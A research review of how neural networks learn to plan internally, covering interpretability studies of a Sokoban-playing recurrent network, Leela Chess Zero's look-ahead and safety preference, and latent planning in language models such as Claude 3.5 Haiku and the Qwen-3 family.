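Guez and colleagues designed a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on the numbers around it and the current picture of the board. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. All ticks use the same weights, so repeating them adds test-time compute but no parameters.

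The training was model-free. It made an action more likely if the rewards that followed were higher than the network had predicted, and less likely if they were lower. The table shows the percentage of new, unfiltered levels that several kinds of network solved.

| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep network with no memory | 14 | 96 |
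| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, designed to imagine future moves | 21 | 84 |
| Plain recurrent network (LSTM) | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC, designed around a search tree | 1 | 57 |

The DRC did better than networks deliberately structured like planners. A high score could still come from very good habits, so Guez and colleagues also gave trained networks extra computation time. They held the agent still for up to ten moves at the start of each level while the network kept updating its memory. With the extra time, five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, solved about 5 percent more of them. A plain recurrent network did not improve. The agent received no new information while it waited, so the DRC's gain came from computation alone.

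### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC that could solve 97.3 percent of new unfiltered levels. They used probes to try to read the direction of each future box push, and also whether the agent itself would later step onto a square and in which direction. In both cases, the possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for the square in question. In the second layer, they scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction of a box push, where 1 means finding every such square with no false alarms. Probes that used the raw picture of the square scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the other. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised this only to about 0.4.

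The network's plan is more like a map, with an arrow on each square that the agent or a box will cross. The network does not seem to store the plan as a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead, probes that read the network's memory did only slightly better than probes that read the raw picture.

The researchers read these arrows tick by tick and saw routes form piece by piece. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they met. The network also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. A few ticks later, it redirected one of them and left that target to the other box, which could reach no other. When the researchers built a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows moved to a detour, but the network sometimes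 kept the longer route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

Those are selected examples. In a broader test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. With more ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. A closer match doesn't show that the plan was good, but the agent also solved more medium and hard levels when given extra ticks before acting.

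Some handmade levels show more clearly how the network uses extra thinking time. In these, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, it can never get into the corridor. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. For corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three moves' worth of extra thinking time to solve at least half. The decoded plans show a route growing back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first push changed once that route reached the entrance.

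A search would produce this result, since a longer corridor takes longer to search. A simpler process might also take longer if information had to spread across the network's grid one square at a time. But the DRC also gives every square a summary of the whole board at each tick, so it does not depend entirely on that spread.

To test whether the agent follows its map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it chose the short one. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. This worked best in the third layer, where the agent walked the long path in 98.8 percent of the first set of levels and pushed the box the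 long way in 80.6 percent of the second. Random patterns of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2 percent.

They also used interventions to help the agent. They tested 200 more corridor levels, all of which it failed without extra time. Adding the right arrows near the entrance let it solve levels from this set without the extra time. Writing part of a plan directly into the memory could therefore replace the time the network needed to work it out.

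### How the network builds and chooses a route

A network can follow a stored plan without having searched for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for two billion moves and confirmed that changing its plan changed its actions. They considered this conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of a search, because they could not find multiple plans stored at once or any mechanism for comparing them.

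In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the missing process by studying the same network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 store future paths. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Some channels hold the next few moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

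Wiping what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the gap is not only due to there being more path channels.

The network builds a plan in roughly four stages, which overlap in time:

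1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place the first arrows next to them.
2. Small blocks of weights, called kernels, extend each route by copying its last arrow to the next square. Some work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The kernels that turn a route are weaker than those that continue it, so routes run straight unless something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing. The kernels also carry these numbers back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can develop.
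4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only one remains.

Small differences can settle the fourth stage quickly. In an invented example, "down" has a strength of 0.55 on some square and "right" has 0.50. Each round, the stronger one gains half the difference between them and the weaker one loses the same amount. The difference doubles every round, from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

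The process involves prediction, because the kernels encode where a box or the agent will be after each move, although the network was never specifically trained to predict this. It also involves comparing routes, which the network does through a race rather than by calculating their lengths. Each route grows only a few squares per tick, so a shorter one usually connects to its target first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this race to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The path channels also do not account for the penalty for each step in the training reward. The researchers therefore describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues an aim of its own through internal reasoning, although here the aim differs from the training reward in a harmless way.

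If the kernels build the routes, as the researchers argue, stronger kernels should support longer routes. They tested this by multiplying the kernels by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, could then solve a 40×40 level. They also found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately.

### The benefit of thinking rises, then fades

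Bush and colleagues tested a snapshot of their network every million moves during the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. For each snapshot, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five moves of thinking time than without it. Snapshots with clearer internal plans gained more from thinking. The ability to improve a plan during the extra time appeared over the same period of training. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results of the interventions.

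The training run that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 lasted about 40 times as long as that window. On medium levels, the benefit of eight moves of thinking rose steeply over the first 70 million moves and later shrank, but on hard levels it kept growing. Both the first version of their paper, from July 2024, and the revision that added probes report this pattern. They show the decline on a graph but don't quantify it.

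The two groups' results are compatible, because Bush and colleagues stopped taking snapshots before the point in training at which the other network's benefit peaked. The decline was also partial. At the end of training, six moves of thinking still raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent, a gain close to the one Guez and colleagues found in 2019.

The next table shows how the network's ordinary play improved over the same training run, with no extra thinking time.

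| Training moves | Unfiltered levels solved (%) | Medium levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 76.6 |

Taufeeque and colleagues offer two explanations for the fading. The network may have learned better heuristics for medium levels and so needed less thinking, which would be a form of amortization. It may also have learned to take extra time on its own when a level needed it, so the time the researchers added made less difference.

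Part of the decline could be because the network had fewer failures left to fix. At the end of training, it failed 23.4 percent of medium levels, and thinking let it solve about a fifth of those. If thinking had also fixed a fifth of the failures at 100 million moves, when the network failed 52.1 percent, the benefit would have been about 10 percentage points. The benefit would then have fallen by more than half with no change in how the network chose its moves. Hard levels leave much more room for improvement, which may be why the benefit kept growing there.

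Training reduced the gain from planning for longer than usual, but the network still relied on the planning it did in its ordinary nine layers of computation per move, rather than going back to habit. Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the path channels of this same network after all two billion moves of training and tested it on medium levels, where extra thinking had become less useful. Its stored plans still mattered a great deal at that difficulty.

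Unlike Labiosa and Hanna's controller, which stopped planning once its few tasks were familiar, the Sokoban network met new levels in every test.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The network keeps computing while the agent walks. In their version of Sokoban, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so a four-step circle subtracts 0.4, while finishing the level adds 10. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller rewards, pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points.

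The researchers counted 13,702 of these circles on the medium levels. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. When the agent had to stand still for six steps first, about 75 percent of these early circles disappeared.

They then replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 percent of cases, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution in the training levels. The agent began no new circle in the next N steps in 98.8 percent of runs after a real circle of N steps, and in 82.4 percent after standing still instead. Standing still therefore had largely the same effect as circling, which suggests that the agent gained time from the circles rather than information or a better position.

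Pacing could also be a leftover flaw that more training would remove, though the ResNet gives some reason to doubt this. The ResNet almost never paces. It has no memory, so it would make the same choice every time it returned to a square and never leave the circle. Training was evidently long enough to remove circles where they were clearly harmful, but they survived in the DRC despite the penalty.

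It is less clear that the network has a mechanism for choosing to pace when it needs more time to plan. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was currently pacing scored only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering yes. The network may have no separate signal for needing more time. The agent might just wander while its plan is unsettled, and training may have kept this tendency because it helps.

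Extra thinking time helps the agent find better solutions as well as preventing hasty first pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved only when it had to stand still and think for six moves first. Without that time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. Across all levels, though, the first box reached a target only after more than six steps, even without extra thinking. In many cases, then, the agent would not have made its mistake while standing still, and must have used the time to find a better solution. The levels that needed more thinking also had longer solutions. They were not clearly the ones that took the most work for A*, a standard search algorithm, so the levels that are hard for the network seem to differ from those that are hard for A*.

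### Two recurrent networks from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have also trained recurrent networks to study how a brain might learn to plan. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) used model-free learning to train a recurrent network on many episodes of the two-step task. After its weights were fixed, the network could still adapt to new rewards through changes in its memory, and its choices had the pattern expected of a planner. Guez and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

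That result is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban studies provide. The two-step task is small enough that a network could make the same choices by habit, having learned a fixed rule such as switching after a win by the rare route. In Sokoban, researchers could read the plan before the agent acted and change the agent's behaviour by changing the plan.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave their network an explicit way to plan. At any point in a maze, it could either move or imagine a route by sampling moves from its own policy. The imagined route was then fed back into the network and could change its next move. Imagining took time that the agent could have spent collecting rewards, so it had to learn when to do it. It learned to imagine more routes when it was further from the goal, and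 people in the same mazes also paused longer when they were further away.

This resembles Keramati and colleagues' rule for rats, but here reinforcement learning found the balance without being given a formula. But the researchers had supplied the option to think, so training only had to teach the network when to use it. The Sokoban network had no such option, and developed both a way to plan and a way to gain time for planning.

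### What the network and the puzzle contribute

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. The boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route, one at each end, and each push affects only nearby squares. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so a route can grow through the memory much as a box moves through the level. A plain recurrent network lacks this layout, which may explain why it solved fewer levels and gained nothing from extra time.

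Repeating the computation before each move helps but is not essential. Bush and colleagues trained two more DRC networks for 100 million moves each, one with nine layers and a single tick, the other with one layer and nine ticks. Both contained maps of future moves that the researchers could use to redirect the agent. The first solved 94.2 percent of new unfiltered levels, and five moves of thinking added 5.3 percentage points on medium levels. The second solved 84.9 percent, and thinking added only 0.8 points. Nine different layers therefore worked better than one layer repeated nine times, although both networks ran the same number of layers before each move.

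More capacity also helped on levels unlike those in training. Guez and colleagues compared the usual DRC with one that had a single layer and a single tick. After training on only 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. Going from four boxes to seven lowered success by 3.5 percent for the larger network and 18.5 percent for the smaller. The larger network had about 300,000 more parameters and used about three times as much computation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of test-time compute.

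Extra thinking time can matter far more on levels unlike those in training, even though its benefit fades on familiar ones. Taufeeque and colleagues modified their network to play on larger boards, and it solved some difficult levels with many more boxes than it had seen in training. It solved one without extra thinking but needed 128 moves of thinking to solve another, compared with the six or so that helped on medium levels.

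Explicit search still solves more levels. Guez and colleagues trained a nine-layer DRC on medium levels, and it solved 80 percent of the hard ones in less than 48 minutes in total. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent but took ten hours.

There is some evidence that the result is not limited to this one design. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man game, also played on a grid. They found similar signs in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers that played Sokoban. The ResNet has no memory between moves and cannot use extra thinking time, so it has to rebuild its plan in a single pass for each move. Its plans for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. In two of four example levels, it had a complete and workable plan for the boxes by the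 tenth block. Their study leaves open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without such a convenient layout.

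## A chess network whose learned preferences override its look-ahead

Boxes in Sokoban move one square at a time, so a network can plan by extending a path across a map of the board. Chess is harder to plan this way, because a queen can cross the board in one move and the opponent can answer every threat. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero still learned to look ahead. In thousands of positions, however, its earlier layers rank a winning move first, but its last layers rank another move above it.

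### Information from two moves ahead

The chess engine Leela normally uses its network to guide a tree search, but the network can also choose a move in a single pass, without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the results of an earlier Leela's searches. It is a transformer that keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. To score a move, the network uses the final numbers for only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

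They wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would not be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with only one winning move, and kept those that met three conditions:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The opponent's reply was predictable enough for the small network to give it at least 50 percent.

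About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook's move is the third.

To test whether h4 affects the choice of the first move, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a pawn. They picked alterations that spoiled Leela's original move but barely affected the small network. They then ran Leela on both boards and copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that move's probability.

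In layer 10, replacing the numbers on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Replacing those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 37 percent.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information back to the first move's landing square, where the network uses it to score the move. Each head has 4,096 entries, each controlling how much information passes from one square to another. Zeroing the entry that links the two landing squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had much less effect.

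Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60 percent of the puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use both a future move and what the piece could do after it.

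A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela can look ahead, but because of how the puzzles were chosen, they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, where many positions may need only rules of thumb. The 92 percent applies to positions with one clearly best line, which Leela had already found. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining puzzles, most of the effects were much weaker, and the special entry in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

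### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025) traced the same network's look-ahead to later moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe could barely identify it. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, especially when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's piece had landed. This head mattered more in positions that led to checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the rest. These results suggest that the network reuses a few mechanisms, each suited to certain patterns, to look different numbers of moves ahead.

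Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, so later moves in both lines affect the decision. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others, and the result does not require a separate step that compares the lines.

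A newer Leela network seems to process alternative moves largely in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". They listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves, and the lists overlapped by only about 7 percent. Removing a feature also changed later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The main comparison between moves may therefore come at the end, when the network turns the scores of all the moves into probabilities.

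Cruz could not determine whether this look-ahead is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network represents future moves and uses them, but researchers have not worked out how it judges where those moves lead. They have largely worked this out for the Sokoban network.

### Winning moves that later layers reject

In all these puzzles except some of Cruz's, Leela chose the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied cases where it did not. They read out a choice of move after each layer, numbered 0 to 14, by cancelling the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the network's normal output stage. When they played these readouts against each other, the Elo rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

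The readings often contained a correct move that the full network did not play. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, using filters for difficulty and forced replies like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier correct moves had been played. This means Leela could follow the winning line after the first move was made for it.

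About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. The network tends to reject the correct move very late. It still solves 63 percent of the puzzles after the last layer's attention step, when only that layer's feed-forward step remains.

Look-ahead still works in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The same entry in layer 12 carried information back from that square, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

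### One rook sacrifice, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, White can capture on g7 with a rook and give check. Black takes the rook, and White then captures Black's queen on h4. The table tracks the probabilities, in percent, of this sacrifice and two other moves.

| Reading | Rook takes on g7 | Queen takes on a7 | King steps to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 53.0 | 27.2 | 0.1 |
| After layer 4 | 54.5 | 31.2 | 0.2 |
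| After layer 10 | 82.7 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| After layer 12 | 80.7 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| After layer 13 | 50.8 | 2.2 | 30.4 |
| Final output | 31.6 | 0.3 | 53.0 |

The full network plays the king move, which loses. It has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Given the position after the rook sacrifice, this output puts White's chance of winning at 99.5 percent. Given the position after the king move, it puts White's chance of losing at 91 percent.

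The last layers also remove the queen's capture on a7, a serious blunder that had ranked second through most of the layers, so the same shift away from aggressive moves corrects one mistake and causes another. The full network is almost 600 Elo points stronger than the readout after layer 13, so the last layer must improve far more choices than it worsens in ordinary play.

Look-ahead doesn't explain the early rows. White has only two captures in this position, and together they already have 80 percent of the probability after layer 0. The rook sacrifice was probably the first choice at that point because it captures something and gives check, long before layer 12 could bring back information about the queen on h4.

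This problem affects the whole set of forgotten puzzles. A puzzle counts if the correct move ranks first at any earlier layer. Early layers often favour captures, and more than three-quarters of the correct moves are captures, so some of the "solutions" must be lucky guesses.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still came first after layer 13. They cut the special entry in layer 12 and a similar one in layer 13 that partly backs it up. The correct move then lost first place in 44 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent when they cut a different prominent entry in each head. So look-ahead was necessary for a large share of these solutions, and the true share could be higher because information can travel by other routes. But the test does not show that look-ahead produced all 8,648 solutions.

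### Steering against safe play

To check whether the late layers really favour safety, the researchers used measures that programmers had written by hand for Stockfish 8, an older chess program. These include the safety of each king and the strength of each side's threats, in hundredths of a pawn. For each layer, they averaged the change in a measure c over all legal moves m, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gave each move:

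preference for c = Σ π(m) × [c after m − c before m]

Suppose a sacrifice would increase White's threats by 60 and a quiet move would increase them by 10. A layer's preference for threats is the average of these increases, weighted by the probability it gives each move. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a preference of 50, while 0.3 and 0.7 give 25. In Leela, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

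Sandmann and colleagues then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most changed each preference in the final output. The strongest result came from shifting the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, after which it solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

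This is causal evidence that a preference for safety affects the choice, but the shift may do more than let the network play a solution it has already found. The shift was about half as large as the activations, and with it the network also solved 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a network that sacrifices more readily will solve more of them even without a stored solution. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that implements the preference, and Stockfish's measures may not match what Leela has learned.

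Lin and colleagues found a similar conflict in the newer network. In one position White can mate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7 percent. Suppressing the feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence. This is a single example, but they found it with a different method and without choosing a direction for its effect on safety.

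### Ruling out the training target

Leela is trained to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles, so if the search had favored the quiet moves, the network would have been doing what it was trained to do. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. By the measure used in training, the reading after layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was in 77.5 percent of cases.

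The target for these positions therefore did not cause the failure. The researchers think that such positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applied it where it fails. Limited capacity could contribute, since the network uses the same weights for every position and may not be able to learn all the exceptions. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, with 10 or 15 layers and a range of widths, but ran the causal tests on only one.

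The network also may not have fully solved the forgotten puzzles. Before the first move, its estimated chance of winning averaged only 21.6 percent in these puzzles, compared with 63.0 percent in solved ones. After the correct move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6 percent. The network uses the same 15 layers to estimate its chance of winning and to choose a move, so it may represent the right future moves without evaluating them as winning. In that case, the preference for safety would decide the move where look-ahead had not identified a winning one, rather than override a completed calculation.

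On either reading, the network has a planning mechanism that affects its choices but doesn't always decide them. So we can't predict what a network will do just from finding look-ahead inside it, or conclude from a bad move that look-ahead was absent. In the brain models, arbitration gives control to habit when habit is likely to be more reliable. Leela's preference for safety may similarly help on average, but nobody has found a signal in the network that tracks whether that preference or look-ahead is more reliable in a given position.

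Later processing also doesn't necessarily favour planning. People who had practised pressing certain keys could override the habit if they had more time, but in Leela's forgotten puzzles the last layers bring back the safe move. Adding search outside the network usually corrects the error, because the search can try the sacrifice and evaluate the resulting position. This takes more search when starting from the network's final output than from the reading after layer 13. In puzzles the network already solves, the last layer instead reduces the search needed.

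## Unspoken planning in language models of different sizes

Training a chess network on the results of search encourages it to look ahead, because those results depend on later moves. A language model mostly learns by predicting human-written text one word at a time. It could write by habit, choosing each word because it tends to follow the words before it, or it could choose a later word first and then pick the words that lead to it. The second method is called latent planning when it happens in the model's activations and not in its text. Several groups have tested whether larger models do more of it.

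### What next-word training rewards

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make it better at predicting each word of real text from the words before it. This can reward planning, since the next word sometimes depends on a later one. English uses "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "doctor", so a model that has already inferred the profession will predict the article better.

A common objection to next-token prediction is that small errors add up. If each word has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a text of 200 words has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, regard this as a failure to carry out a plan, which checking and backtracking might fix. They are more concerned that a model might never learn to plan. During training, a method called teacher forcing always gives the model the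 correct earlier words, even if it would have got them wrong. This supplies words that the model would otherwise have had to plan for.

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated the problem with a simple route-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central point. Given a shuffled list of all the connections, the model has to write the route from the centre to a goal at the end of one path. Only the first step requires planning, and even that is easy for a model that traces the route back from the goal. In training, however, the model sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can find the second by looking up one connection. The same trick works for each later step, so the model can predict all of these steps without considering the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

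Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to trace the route backwards only from predicting the first step. It gets no partial credit there, because a trace with one mistake is as likely to end at the wrong path as a trace with many. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 examples. All three ended up guessing the first step, so with five paths they found the right route about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end.

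The training method hardly penalises a model for guessing the first step of a path and looking up the rest. Suppose there are five paths of four steps each. If the model is given the correct earlier steps, it gets 80 percent of the steps right, since (0.2 + 3) / 4 = 0.8. On its own, it completes the correct path one time in five.

The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the route backwards from the goal. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the models then failed to learn even the training examples. So the networks could represent a solution that ordinary training did not find. But this task is unusually harsh, because everything depends on one word and there are no smaller clues to learn from. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that models trained to write stories similarly learn to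 resolve a plot but not to prepare for the resolution.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provided what Hanna and Ameisen regard as the first causal evidence of latent planning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

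The researchers broke Haiku's activations down into features with recognisable meanings, much as Lin and colleagues did with a chess network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for making a comparison, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its end. They could also make the line end in "green" by inserting a feature for that word, but only if they inserted it at the line break.

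In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku can write toward a word that is active at the line break, but weaker evidence that it usually picks such a word itself. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

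Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once, which comes closer to comparing options than a single stored target would. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. The experiment can't show whether size matters, because it covers only one model, whose size Anthropic has not published.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

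Hanna and Ameisen made the most direct test of size, using five models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for latent planning:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word or idea, and this representation causes the word to appear later in the text.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

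A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That would be forward planning if that representation later caused the model to write "Austin". It would probably not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test, because the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The researchers used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that wrote "a" out of habit would be right 77 percent of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. In another test, the prompt describes a number of animals leaving, and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number that remain. Every model did well on the more common words, "a" and "are". The table shows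 how often they produced the less common ones when those were correct.

| Parameters | "An" | "Is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | More often than at 4 billion | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80 percent | Always |

Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain the small models' failures. Small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer when they needed to write it, but did not use it to choose the verb.

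The researchers found features inside the models that represent the planned word. In the 14-billion-parameter model, an "accountant" feature activated features for saying "an". Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Raising them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, while raising randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the right answer was "a", so planning mattered mainly when the model had to go against its habit of saying "a".

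The plan works largely through later features that select the article, rather than through the accountant feature favouring "an" directly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, the effects became much weaker.

Raising the activation of the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already had part of the mechanism. These models had many planning features active when they chose "an" correctly and far fewer when they didn't. Whether or not they chose correctly, the smallest models had few active planning features and the largest had many.

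### Rhyming without preparing the line

Couplets require planning over a longer stretch of text, and the Qwen models planned them much less than Haiku did. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if matching vowels count as rhymes. It usually showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made it retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, and it then chose a word to match.

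To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those of another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, given that the larger model rhymed only 60 percent of the time without the intervention.

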